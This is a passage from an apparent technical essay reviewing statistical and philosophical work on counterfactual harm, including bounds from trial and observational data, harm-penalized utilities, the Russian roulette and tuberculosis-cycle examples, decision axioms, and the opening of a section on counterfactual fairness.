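where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under each action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If $a$ is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% when $\rho = 0$, 31% when $\rho = 0.5$, and zero when $\rho = 1$. Li and colleagues accept that outcome data cannot determine $\rho$ and recommend trying a range of values.

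They first tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 individuals and 20 time steps. In a linear simulation, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced the average harm from 0.126 to 0.070 and the outcome from 2.304 to 2.264. (The paper's figure gives the weight for this result as 0.5, but the detailed results for that weight show a harm of 0.043 and an outcome of 1.712.) In a nonlinear simulation, harm fell from 0.096 to 0.036 and the outcome from 3.780 to 3.393.

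These simulations don't contain the conflict that motivates the method. The noise in the outcome is the same under both actions, so if an action is worse for anyone in a given state, it is worse for everyone in that state, and an action that is better on average harms no one. The losses counted as harm therefore come from states where the action is worse on average, which the definition excludes. The printed formula counts these losses even when the policy chose the reference action.

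The other test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations, including the reference. A policy trained without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. With penalty weights of 5 and 7, the harm rate fell by 58% to 76%, to between 0.065 and 0.113, while the outcome fell by 13% to 19%. The treatment choices in the original records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

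Li and colleagues repeated the HIV analysis with $\rho$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. The unpenalized policy has the same harm rate, 0.268, each time, although their formula should generally give a different rate for each value. They apparently varied $\rho$ when training the penalized policies but measured harm with a single value. If so, the analysis shows how $\rho$ affects the learned policy, but not how much a given policy's reported harm rate depends on it.

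## Can counterfactual harm be estimated from data?

Li and colleagues had to assume a value for $\rho$, the correlation between a patient's two potential outcomes, because it cannot be estimated from outcome data. Anyone estimating counterfactual harm has the same problem, even with a perfect randomized trial, because no patient is in both arms. Tian and Pearl (2000) point out in *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* that outcome frequencies alone do not determine quantities like counterfactual harm, even when no hidden factor influences both treatment and outcome.

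### What a trial leaves open

Let $p_0$ be the survival rate without treatment, $p_1$ the survival rate with it, and $h$ the share of people who would live untreated but die if treated. When survival is all that matters and the default is no treatment, $h$ is the expected harm. The four types of patient then have these shares:

| | Lives if treated | Dies if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives if untreated | $p_0 - h$ | $h$ | $p_0$ |
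| Dies if untreated | $p_1 - p_0 + h$ | $1 - p_1 - h$ | $1 - p_0$ |
| Total | $p_1$ | $1 - p_1$ | 1 |

A trial gives the totals but not the four shares inside the table. The only other constraint is that no share can be negative, which gives

$$\max\{0,\ p_0 - p_1\} \le h \le \min\{p_0,\ 1 - p_1\}.$$

With 50% survival untreated and 80% treated, $h$ lies between 0 and 0.2. At one extreme, out of 100 patients, 50 live either way, the treatment saves 30, and 20 die either way. At the other, 30 live either way, the treatment saves 50, and it kills 20. Every value in between also fits the data. Treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10%, but both would produce these trial results. Enrolling more patients would make the survival estimates more precise without narrowing the range for $h$.

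The gap between the bounds is the smallest of $p_0$, $1 - p_0$, $p_1$ and $1 - p_1$, so the bounds are most useful when one of the outcomes is almost certain. If 99% of treated patients survive, the treatment kills at most 1%. If half survive in each arm, the treatment could kill anywhere from none to half of patients. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) report in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that, for outcomes with more than two values, the results tend to be uninformative under plausible assumptions.

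### Covariates

One way to narrow the bounds is to compute them separately for patients with different covariates, meaning characteristics recorded before treatment. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the tightest possible bounds come from averaging the bounds for each group:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ p_0(L) - p_1(L)\}\big] \le h \le \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p_0(L),\ 1 - p_1(L)\}\big],$$

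where $L$ is the patient's covariates. In a randomized trial this needs no new assumption.

Suppose half of the patients in our trial have a certain blood marker. Treatment lowers survival from 80% to 60% among patients with the marker and raises it from 20% to 100% among the rest. The overall survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with it. The treatment kills between 20% and 40% of patients with the marker and none of the others, who all survive on it. It therefore kills between 10% and 20% of all patients, so we now know that the harm isn't zero.

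Kallus also proves that covariates give a single value for $h$ only in degenerate cases, where for practically every kind of patient the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options. In a simulation where half of the people do well under each option, the share harmed can be anywhere from 0 to 50% when the covariates predict nothing. The bounds narrow toward 25% as the covariates approach complete information.

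Kallus's case study uses an experiment with unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, counseling from a public agency or counseling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counseling would have a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well make the switch, especially if it also saved money. The lower bound on the share harmed is zero without covariates, but when they are included, both the bound and its confidence limit are above zero. He therefore concludes that the switch must leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found. He found the same for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counseling. The covariates were not very informative. The individuals who would lose out cannot be identified from the data.

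The lower bound supports counterfactual definitions of harm less than it may seem to. It is positive only when some group does worse *on average* under the new option, which someone who rejects counterfactuals can also detect and object to. Kallus shows that if the decision-maker gives each group the option with the better average, the lower bound is always zero, compared with giving everyone the other option. In the blood marker example, such a policy treats only patients without the marker, which raises survival to 90% and harms nobody. In general, the data can never prove that such a policy harms anyone, but they usually can't rule it out either.

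### Records of what people choose

What people do when nobody assigns them a treatment also provides information. For this reason, Mueller and Pearl (2022) discuss combining trials with observational records in *Personalized Decision Making*. Tian and Pearl derived the bounds for such combined data, and for some combinations the upper and lower bounds are equal.

Suppose three hospitals have 300 patients each and the results of our trial apply at all three, so in each hospital 150 patients would live if untreated and 240 would live if treated. In each hospital 100 patients choose the drug, and 40 of them live. The hospitals differ only in what happens to the 200 who decline it.

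| Hospital | Survivors among the 200 who decline | Drug takers who would have lived untreated | Drug takers killed by the drug | Share of all patients the drug harms or would harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 10 to 50 | 3% to 17% |
| C | 50 | 100 | 60 | 20% |

In hospital A, all 150 patients who would live untreated declined the drug. None of the drug takers would have lived without it, so it killed none of them. In hospital C, only 50 of those who declined lived, so the other 100 patients who would live untreated must be the drug takers. Sixty of them died, and the drug killed all 60. In hospital B, 60 drug takers died, but only 50 drug takers would have lived untreated, so the drug killed at most 50. It killed at least 10, because only 40 drug takers lived.

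The patients who declined the drug would all have lived on it, so it would have harmed none of them. The trial implies 240 survivors if everyone takes the drug, and only 40 of these are among the patients who took it, so the other 200 must be the patients who declined.

A patient's choice works here like another covariate, and it can be very informative because people may choose on the basis of symptoms or fears that no one wrote down. But the records would be misleading without the trial. The drug harms nobody in hospital A, even though patients who take it survive less often than the others (40% against 75%). It harms a fifth of all patients in hospital C, where those who take it survive more often (40% against 25%).

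The calculation assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug works equally well whether a patient chooses it or a researcher assigns it. The data can expose some violations of these assumptions. If 170 of the patients who declined had lived, for example, the records would contradict the trial, which implies that at most 150 would survive without treatment. But the two sources can be consistent even when the assumptions are false. Volunteers for a trial are often healthier than other patients, and a modest difference could change the estimate a lot.

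Mueller and Pearl also raise a practical obstacle in a later note, *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (2023). Their method needs the survival rate in each arm of a trial, but medical researchers often report only the difference between the two. If we knew only that a treatment raises survival by 30 percentage points, it could harm as many as 35% of patients, which is possible if 35% survive untreated and 65% survive treated.

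### Assumptions about the pairing

Researchers who can't narrow the bounds with data sometimes make an assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related. For survival rates of 50% and 80%, three common assumptions lead to very different estimates of harm.

| Assumption | Share harmed | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: treatment never makes anyone worse off | 0% | A lower bound above 0% |
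| The outcomes are not negatively correlated | 0% to 10% | A lower bound above 10% |
| The outcomes are independent | 10% | Bounds that exclude 10% |

Some earlier research that Kallus mentions assumes an upper limit on the share of people harmed, whereas monotonicity assumes that no one is harmed. Allowing for some harm better reflects the uncertainty, but someone still has to choose the limit.

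The second assumption is that patients who would do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well when treated. Then the share who live either way is at least $p_0 p_1$, and so

$$h \le p_0 - p_0 p_1 = p_0(1 - p_1) = 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

This halves the upper bound. The assumption is often plausible, since young and otherwise healthy patients tend to do better on almost any treatment. But it would fail for treatment 2 if robust patients were more likely to be allergic.

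Assuming independence gives an exact figure in place of the upper limit of 0.1. The assumption is convenient but hard to believe in many settings. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses it in an invented example about bail, in which 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would avoid it under cash bail. Independence implies that 12% of all defendants would be rearrested under cash bail but not if released. The rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0% to 14%. Someone prone to reoffend is probably prone to it with or without bail, so I expect the true figure in such a case to be well below 12%.

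Data can sometimes test assumptions like these, so Sawant and Stensrud slightly overstate the problem when they call them untestable in principle. The data from hospital C would refute all three assumptions, and the data from hospital A would confirm monotonicity, if the trial really applies there. But when the bounds leave a gap, more data of the same kind cannot show where in the gap the true value lies. An assumption that picks a point in the gap is therefore strictly untestable, and choosing different points can lead to different decisions.

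### Decisions under bounds

A decision-maker can also leave $h$ unknown and ask which action is best in the worst case. Suppose a doctor uses the harm-penalized utility with harm aversion $\lambda$. Compared with no treatment, the value of treating is the gain in survival minus the extra penalty for harm:

$$(p_1 - p_0) - \lambda h = 0.3 - \lambda h.$$

If the doctor knows only that $h$ is between 0 and 0.2, the answer depends on what "worst case" means.

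A doctor who maximizes the lowest possible value assumes $h = 0.2$, where treatment is worth $0.3 - 0.2\lambda$, so she treats only if $\lambda$ is below 1.5. A doctor who minimizes the largest possible regret also considers what she might lose by not treating. If she withholds the drug and it is harmless, she loses 0.3. If she gives it and $h$ is 0.2, she loses $0.2\lambda - 0.3$. The second loss is smaller when $\lambda$ is below 3, so she treats in more cases than the first doctor.

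With $\lambda = 2$, the two doctors disagree. The first withholds a drug that would raise survival from 50% to 80%, because it might kill 20% of patients and she counts each of those deaths three times. She gives up a large gain in survival to avoid a possible harm that no trial can rule out. The second doctor gives the drug. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang have developed worst-case methods for learning treatment policies from data under asymmetric utilities like the first doctor's, which count killing a patient as worse than failing to save one.

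A hard limit on harm has the same difficulty. If a regulator allows an AI system to cause at most 10% harm, the trial can't show whether this drug complies. A regulator who demands proof of compliance would ban treatment 1 along with treatment 2.

### Utilities that need no pairing

The bounds matter only because a harm penalty makes the expected utility depend on $h$. Some utilities depend on both potential outcomes but have an expected value that doesn't depend on $h$, and we can find them from the table of four types. We write $u_{\text{saved}}$, $u_{\text{killed}}$, $u_{\text{lives}}$ and $u_{\text{dies}}$ for the value of treating a patient whom the drug saves, one whom it kills, one who lives either way and one who dies either way.

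Now raise $h$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ while keeping both survival rates the same. The shares of saved and killed patients each rise by $\varepsilon$, and the other two shares each fall by $\varepsilon$. The expected utility of treating changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(u_{\text{saved}} + u_{\text{killed}} - u_{\text{lives}} - u_{\text{dies}}).$$

No trial can detect this change in $h$. So a trial can determine the expected utility in every population only if the expression in brackets is zero, or equivalently if

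$$u_{\text{saved}} - u_{\text{dies}} = u_{\text{lives}} - u_{\text{killed}}.$$

The difference in utility between surviving and dying on the drug must be the same whether or not the patient would have lived untreated. The harm-penalized utility violates this condition, because the difference is 1 if the patient would have died untreated and $1 + \lambda$ if the patient would have lived.

A utility is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome. Koch and Imai proved a general result in 2025, which Koch and colleagues describe as showing that additive utilities are the largest class of counterfactual utilities whose expected values are identifiable. A non-additive utility may still have an identifiable expected value in special populations, such as one where every treated patient survives.

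Additive utilities can still depend on counterfactual outcomes. For example, a judge might assign a loss to detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Nobody can observe whether this is true of a person in jail, but a randomized trial can estimate the average loss, because it depends only on how often released people stay out of trouble.

Additivity removes the asymmetry between harm and benefit that motivated the harm penalty. If treatment is neutral for a patient whose survival it doesn't affect, then the loss from killing a patient must equal the gain from saving one. A designer must therefore choose between a penalty for harm and an objective that trials can always evaluate.

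### What an AI system believes about harm

Besides the harm an action actually causes, a safety auditor may want to know how much harm an AI system *believes* its action would cause, for example to tell a reckless system from a misinformed one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about this from the system's decisions and their results, without access to its internal model of the world. They define a belief as a probability derived from a causal model that accounts for the system's behavior, and they make no claim about how the system works inside.

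The paper assumes that the system correctly predicts the results of each decision and that every result is either good or bad. Even then, the system's behavior only bounds the harm it believes its decision would cause, and the bounds are the same as for a trial. (The formula printed in the paper appears to omit a "1 −", but these bounds follow from the paper's own definition of harm.) A system that knows that 50% of patients survive without the drug and 80% survive with it may believe that the drug kills anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients.

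In their setting the system maximizes expected utility, so it would prescribe the drug in either case, and the prescription does not show which belief it holds. If the system were instead harm-averse, and an auditor knew that it used a harm penalty with $\lambda = 2$, a prescription would show that it believed the harm to be at most 15%. But the auditor would have to know $\lambda$, because a system with a lower $\lambda$ could make the same choice while believing the harm to be greater.

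Bellot and colleagues also consider systems whose predictions are only roughly right. The bounds are wider for these systems. If the system's estimate of each survival rate could be off by 5 percentage points, it might believe that the drug kills as many as 25%. They find that behavior constrains a system's beliefs about counterfactual fairness even less.

They take their results as support for designing AI systems' world models and inferring what those models contain. Inferring a model's contents might show an auditor what the model implies about harm, but not whether that is true. A system trained only on data from trials like this one would have no evidence for choosing between 0% and 20%.

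## Is it coherent to choose actions by counterfactual harm?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the counterfactual approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". They argue that even a doctor who knew exactly how many patients would die with a drug but live without it should ignore that number. The doctor should consider only how often patients like the one being treated recover with the drug and without it, and choose the option with the higher rate.

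### The case for ignoring counterfactuals

Their simplest argument is that choosing the option with the higher recovery rate for each patient leads to more recoveries than any other rule based on the same information. Whenever a counterfactual rule chooses differently, we can expect fewer people to recover.

They illustrate this with an example from Mueller and Pearl. In a trial, 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and the rates are the same for men and women. Records of what patients choose for themselves differ between the sexes, and combining these records with the trial results happens to determine the harm exactly.

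| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Recover without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Recover only with the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Recover only without the drug | 0% | 21% |

Mueller and Pearl hold that who is harmed matters as well as how many recover. The drug harms 21% of men and no women, which the trial alone could not show. It benefits 49% of men, but a doctor who counts each harm three times as heavily as each benefit ($\lambda = 2$ in the harm-penalized utility) would withhold it from them, because 49 is less than $3 \times 21 = 63$. Dawid and Senn reply that only 21% of men would then recover instead of 49%, and they find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

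The doctor has a better option if he or she can ask the men what they want. In the records, 70% of men choose the drug. The figures imply that these men never recover without it and that the other 30% never recover with it. If every man got what he asked for, 70% would recover and the drug would harm nobody. Someone who cares only about recovery rates would also prefer this policy, so Dawid and Senn recommend finding out more about the patient instead of estimating counterfactuals.

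Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, give this approach its own definition of harm. An action $x$ does interventionist harm to a patient with characteristics $l$ if its expected utility is lower than that of the default $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid x, l] < \mathbb{E}[u \mid \bar{x}, l].$$

Here $l$ contains only characteristics for which the decision-maker knows which option is better on average. Giving a man the drug does interventionist harm if the doctor knows he would decline it, but not if the doctor doesn't know what he wants.

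Sarvet and Stensrud support this definition with a standard account of medical ethics, in which the duty not to harm includes a duty not to impose undue risks. If trials show that a new drug is as good on average as the old one, a doctor who prescribes it has taken due care, even if it kills someone the old drug would have saved. This is a sensible standard for blaming doctors but an odd definition of harm, because it implies that a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to a drug with good odds has suffered no interventionist harm, and that a patient who recovers after taking a drug with poor odds has suffered it.

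They object to counterfactual policies partly because more people will generally die under them, and partly because nobody can check how well the policies work. A patient never learns whether they would have lived under the other treatment, so no one can compare two policies by observing the utility they produced. In their view, a government that adopted such a policy would force everyone to conform to an unverifiable metaphysics. Dawid and Senn go further and doubt that potential outcomes exist unless the universe is fully deterministic.

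Courts seem to ask counterfactual questions when they decide whether a patient would have survived "but for" the doctor's actions. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that if the law requires certainty, a court can instead ask two ordinary questions, whether such patients always survive without the treatment and whether they always die with it. But if a court asked only whether the treatment was *probably* to blame, the survival rates with and without it would often not be enough to decide.

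Mueller and Pearl objected strongly to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, respond with a result that the two approaches always agree about whether there is harm, so supporters of either would make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. A result in their earlier article may explain why. Records of patients' choices raise the lower bound on counterfactual harm exactly when knowing those choices would also improve decisions based on recovery rates. For the men, the records raise the lower bound from 0 to 21%, and knowing what they want raises recovery from 49% to 70%. For the women, neither figure changes.

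The agreement no longer holds if the doctor cannot find out what each man wants and has to treat all the men or none. A harm penalty therefore matters most where nobody can tell in advance whom the action would harm.

### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case where telling in advance is impossible. A player has to fire one of two guns at themselves. With the default gun the chance of death is 1/6, and with the other it is 1/7, so we can think of revolvers with six and seven chambers and one bullet each. The two outcomes are independent. Out of every 42 players, on average:

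| | Lives with the seven-chamber gun | Dies with the seven-chamber gun |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with the six-chamber gun | 30 | 5 |
| Dies with the six-chamber gun | 6 | 1 |

Switching to the seven-chamber gun saves six players and kills five. Suppose a rule gives half a point for each life saved by switching and takes away a full point for each life lost. The expected score for switching is

$$0.5 \times \frac{6}{42} - \frac{5}{42} = -\frac{1}{21},$$

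so the rule recommends the six-chamber gun, which kills seven players in 42 instead of six. This is the harm-penalized utility with $\lambda = 1$, divided by two. The result doesn't require such strong harm aversion, since any $\lambda$ above 0.2 leads to the same choice.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think the mistake is to treat the result of a spin as a fact about the player. Nothing distinguishes the five players whom switching "kills" from the six whom it "saves" except where the bullet happened to stop. Their remedy is to use stochastic potential outcomes, in which a player's potential outcome with each gun is a chance of survival instead of life or death. Every player's chance then rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching harms nobody, and its score is

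$$0.5 \times \left(\frac{6}{7} - \frac{5}{6}\right) = \frac{1}{84}.$$

The rule still penalizes losses more than it rewards gains, but it now averages over luck before it compares the two options, not afterwards.

Gelman and Mikhaeil don't want to average over everything. Suppose the current antidote for a deadly snakebite works for everyone except the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition, and a health service can offer only one. The probabilities of death are the same as in the gun example, but here switching kills particular people whom the old antidote would have saved. Gelman and Mikhaeil allow that a rule against doing harm may favor the old antidote in this case.

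The distinction between luck and personal traits is not always clear. In another of their examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. A customer's number is a fixed but irrelevant fact about them, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat it as luck. They see having to make such choices explicit as an advantage.

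This also affects the harm of treatment 2, which was 0.1 when robustness and the allergy were independent traits of the patient. If both instead depend on luck and could turn out differently each time, everyone's chance of survival rises from 50% to 80%, and the harm is zero. A trial would give the same results either way, and nobody can repeat a fatal treatment on the same patient to see whether the outcome changes. The remedy gives a sensible answer for the guns because we know how guns work. In medicine, we would need to know how much of the variation between patients is luck, which may be as hard to find out as the harm.

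### Two replies to the roulette example

Koch and colleagues reply that the original rule is not always absurd. In their bail example, release corresponds to the six-chamber gun and cash bail to the seven-chamber gun, with rearrest in place of death. A judge who releases everyone accepts one more rearrest per 42 defendants. They think this can be reasonable, because a judge may care more about avoiding the harms of state coercion than about the crimes it prevents.

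Many people would agree with the judge, but not necessarily because of counterfactual harm. Cash bail can burden a defendant whether or not it changes what they do. A judge could account for this burden by subtracting a fixed amount from the utility of imposing bail, and would then favor release if that amount exceeded 1/42 of the value of preventing one rearrest. This utility depends only on the decision and what actually happens. Koch and colleagues mention such a deduction to show that ordinary utilities can also look reasonable in one setting and silly in another.

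They also criticize the remedy. Let $y_0$ be 1 if the player lives with the six-chamber gun and 0 otherwise, and let $y_1$ be the same for the seven-chamber gun. We can write the score for switching in two ways:

$$0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y_1 > y_0\} - \mathbf{1}\{y_1 < y_0\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.5\, y_1(1 - y_0) - y_0(1 - y_1),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The two formulas always agree when the outcomes are life or death. But if we insert the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7, the formula on the left gives 0.5 and recommends switching, while the one on the right gives $-1/21$ and recommends against it. Gelman and Mikhaeil have a natural way to choose, since their own formula compares the utilities of the two options, but a table of payoffs for life and death would not determine which formula to use.

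Koch and colleagues also object that the remedy removes the asymmetry it was meant to preserve. Once the remedy reduces each option to a survival rate, the rule chooses the higher rate, as Dawid and Senn would. This is true for the guns but less convincing for the snakebite, because Gelman and Mikhaeil average only over luck within one person, so a loss to one person can still count for more than a gain to another.

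### The tuberculosis cycle

The roulette example has two options. With three, choosing by counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. There are six possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best:

1. Death within a year
2. Tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics
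3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. Latent tuberculosis
5. Cure with side effects
6. Cure without side effects

| Option | Share with the worse outcome | Share with the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop strong resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop weaker resistance (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

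Sawant and Stensrud define harm as the share of patients who would do worse on a new treatment than on the current one. Trials of these treatments give only bounds:

| Switch | Share harmed |
|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong antibiotics to weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 |

The top row comes from the following calculation. Strong antibiotics harm only patients who would have kept latent tuberculosis but instead develop strong resistance. Half of all patients develop this resistance, and at most 1/6 of all patients would otherwise have died, so the drugs harm at least $1/2 - 1/6 = 1/3$ of all patients.

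Each patient has a different outcome under each option, so every switch either harms or benefits them. A hospital that switches whenever doing so would benefit at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak antibiotics. But weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment, so the hospital would go back to treating nobody and repeat the cycle.

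Knowing the exact share of patients with each combination of outcomes wouldn't prevent this. Sawant and Stensrud give a joint distribution with four types of patient, and healthier patients tend to do better under every option. (One entry in the paper is misprinted, and is corrected here to match the trial results.)

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
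| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each switch in the cycle, including the return to no treatment, benefits exactly two thirds of these patients and harms the other third.

The cycle disappears if the hospital keeps one default throughout, because each option then has a single harm score, and numbers cannot form a cycle. For the same four types of patient, the shares harmed are:

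| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: strong antibiotics | Default: weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each column is a consistent ranking, but all three differ. The cycle comes from changing the default after each switch. Such changes are realistic, since Sawant and Stensrud compare each new treatment with the standard of care, which changes when doctors adopt something better. An AI system that updated its default in the same way could cycle too.

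The cycle also depends on counting harms without considering their size, so a patient who gets side effects counts as much as one who dies. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge this as a drawback of the measure. Richens and colleagues' harm-penalized utility weighs the size of each loss and cannot produce this cycle, even if the default changes. An agent using it switches only if the gain in expected utility is at least $\lambda$ times the expected harm. Every harmful switch it accepts therefore raises expected utility, so a series of them can never lead back to the start.

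If two switches in a row are each acceptable, switching directly from the first option to the last is always acceptable too. The loss from the direct switch is never greater than the combined losses from the two steps, while the gains in expected utility add up exactly. So the example is a good reason not to choose treatments by counting the people harmed, but not a reason to reject the formula that Richens and colleagues proposed.

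Interventionist harm avoids cycles because each option has one expected utility, but someone still has to choose the utilities. If each outcome's utility is its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud give two other reasonable-looking scales. One puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the other reverses that order.

### The axioms

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities based on counterfactuals violate the axioms of classical decision theory. These axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose possible results have known probabilities.

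- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If you like $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, you like $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- **Independence.** If you prefer $p$ to $q$, you also prefer a mixture of $p$ and $r$ to a mixture of $q$ and $r$ in the same proportions.
- **Continuity.** If you prefer $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$, and another is worse.

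Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Koch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't restrict what can count as a result. They let a result include the decision, the person's characteristics and the person's outcomes under every available decision. "Treated and survived, but would have died untreated" and "treated and survived, and would have survived anyway" are then different results, so a utility function can value them differently. The theorem still applies, so choosing by expected counterfactual utility, including by the rule that recommends the six-chamber gun, satisfies all four axioms.

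The axioms can fail if we describe each option only by the outcomes that actually occur. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of lotteries is the first with each prize a quarter as likely, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both. Koch and colleagues show that a utility with a penalty for regret can produce these choices. They violate independence if the result includes only the money received, but not if it also includes what the other lottery would have paid.

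They treat the tuberculosis cycle in the same way. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment is a different result from choosing them over weak antibiotics. The three comparisons therefore involve six different results, which can be ranked without a cycle.

This is correct, but it makes transitivity very easy to satisfy, and it doesn't help a doctor who has to choose one of the three treatments. Koch and colleagues recommend making that choice with a single utility function that depends on the patient's outcomes under all three options. Each treatment then has one score, as it does with a fixed default. But the ranking of two treatments can depend on how well the third one works, even if the doctor cannot currently prescribe it.

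Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy does worse by this standard. In Koch and colleagues' version of it, treating a population is worth 0.5 if treatment raises the survival rate and 0 otherwise, so treating a population in which the drug saves everyone is better than treating one in which it kills everyone. If the drug saves 40% of a population and kills the other 60%, treatment lowers the survival rate from 60% to 40%. Treating this mixed population is therefore worth 0, the same as treating one in which the drug kills everyone, but independence requires it to rank higher. An additive utility avoids this violation but also loses the extra penalty for causing a death.

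### Is a consistent rule acceptable?

Koch and colleagues identify the axiom on which the two sides disagree. Under this axiom, we should be indifferent between two situations that involve the same decision, the same kind of patient and the same distribution of actual outcomes. The only utilities that satisfy it along with the other four axioms are those that ignore counterfactuals. It then makes no difference whether treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived or kills 20% of patients who would have lived, as long as 80% survive in both cases. Dawid and Senn accept this and Richens and colleagues do not, but both positions are consistent.

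The theorem therefore shows that choosing actions by counterfactual harm can be coherent, but it gives no reason to be averse to harm. Someone who always chose the gun that killed more people could satisfy all four axioms. Koch and colleagues leave the choice of utility to the decision-maker's ethical and legal judgment, and regard the statistician's task as finding the best decision for that utility.

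In the snakebite example, patients who don't know which genetic condition they have are more likely to survive with the new antidote, and presumably all of them would ask for it. A health service with $\lambda = 1$ would refuse them all in order to protect the five in 42 whom the new antidote would kill, even though those five would have asked for it too. This is hard to justify to the patients. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that such caution might be defended because people may resent losing control over their own lives, or because a firm principle against doing harm might be worth keeping even if it sometimes leads to worse decisions. The first defence is weak when everyone affected would choose the change. The second needs evidence that the principle prevents more deaths elsewhere, or protects something else worth those deaths.

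The size of the penalty also matters. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent would still choose treatment 1 over treatment 2, which avoids harm without causing more deaths. It would also choose the seven-chamber gun and the new antidote.

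## What does counterfactual fairness require of a decision?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a requirement that rules out the lender who approved men born on even days and women born on odd days. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ everything else on record about a person before the decision, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction or decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every person with $X = x$ and $A = a$,

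$$P\big(\hat{Y}(a) = y \mid X = x, A = a\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}(a') = y \mid X = x, A = a\big)$$

for every possible decision $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute.

The left side is the ordinary probability that this person receives decision $y$. On the right, $\hat{Y}(a')$ is the decision the same person would have received with attribute $a'$. We compute it by abduction, action and prediction, where the action step changes the attribute. Anything in $X$ that the attribute influences changes too, and the decision rule uses the changed values. Both sides condition on the actual $x$ and $a$ because these are our evidence about who the person is.

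Counterfactual fairness requires the two probabilities to match, but not the decisions. A lender who tosses a fair coin for each applicant is counterfactually fair, even though a second toss might have come out differently. A lender who refuses everybody is also counterfactually fair, because the definition doesn't require a decision to be accurate or useful.

Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the approval rate be the same whether we set everyone's attribute to $a$ or $a'$. They rejected it because it constrains only an average. The lender who decides by birthday satisfies it, since half of all applicants would get a loan either way.

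### A test score with a group effect

Suppose a university selects applicants by a test score, and coaching adds 10 points to the score of everyone in group 1. Let $A = 1$ for members of that group and $A = 0$ for everyone else, and let $U$ be ability, which has the same distribution in both groups. Then

$$X = U + 10A.$$

An applicant in group 0 scores 70, so her ability is 70. If she had been in group 1, she would have scored 80. The university could rank applicants by score or by estimated ability, $X - 10A$.

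| Ranking by | Her actual rating | Change only the recorded group (A = 1, X = 70) | Counterfactual (A = 1, X = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Estimated ability | 70 | 60 | 70 |

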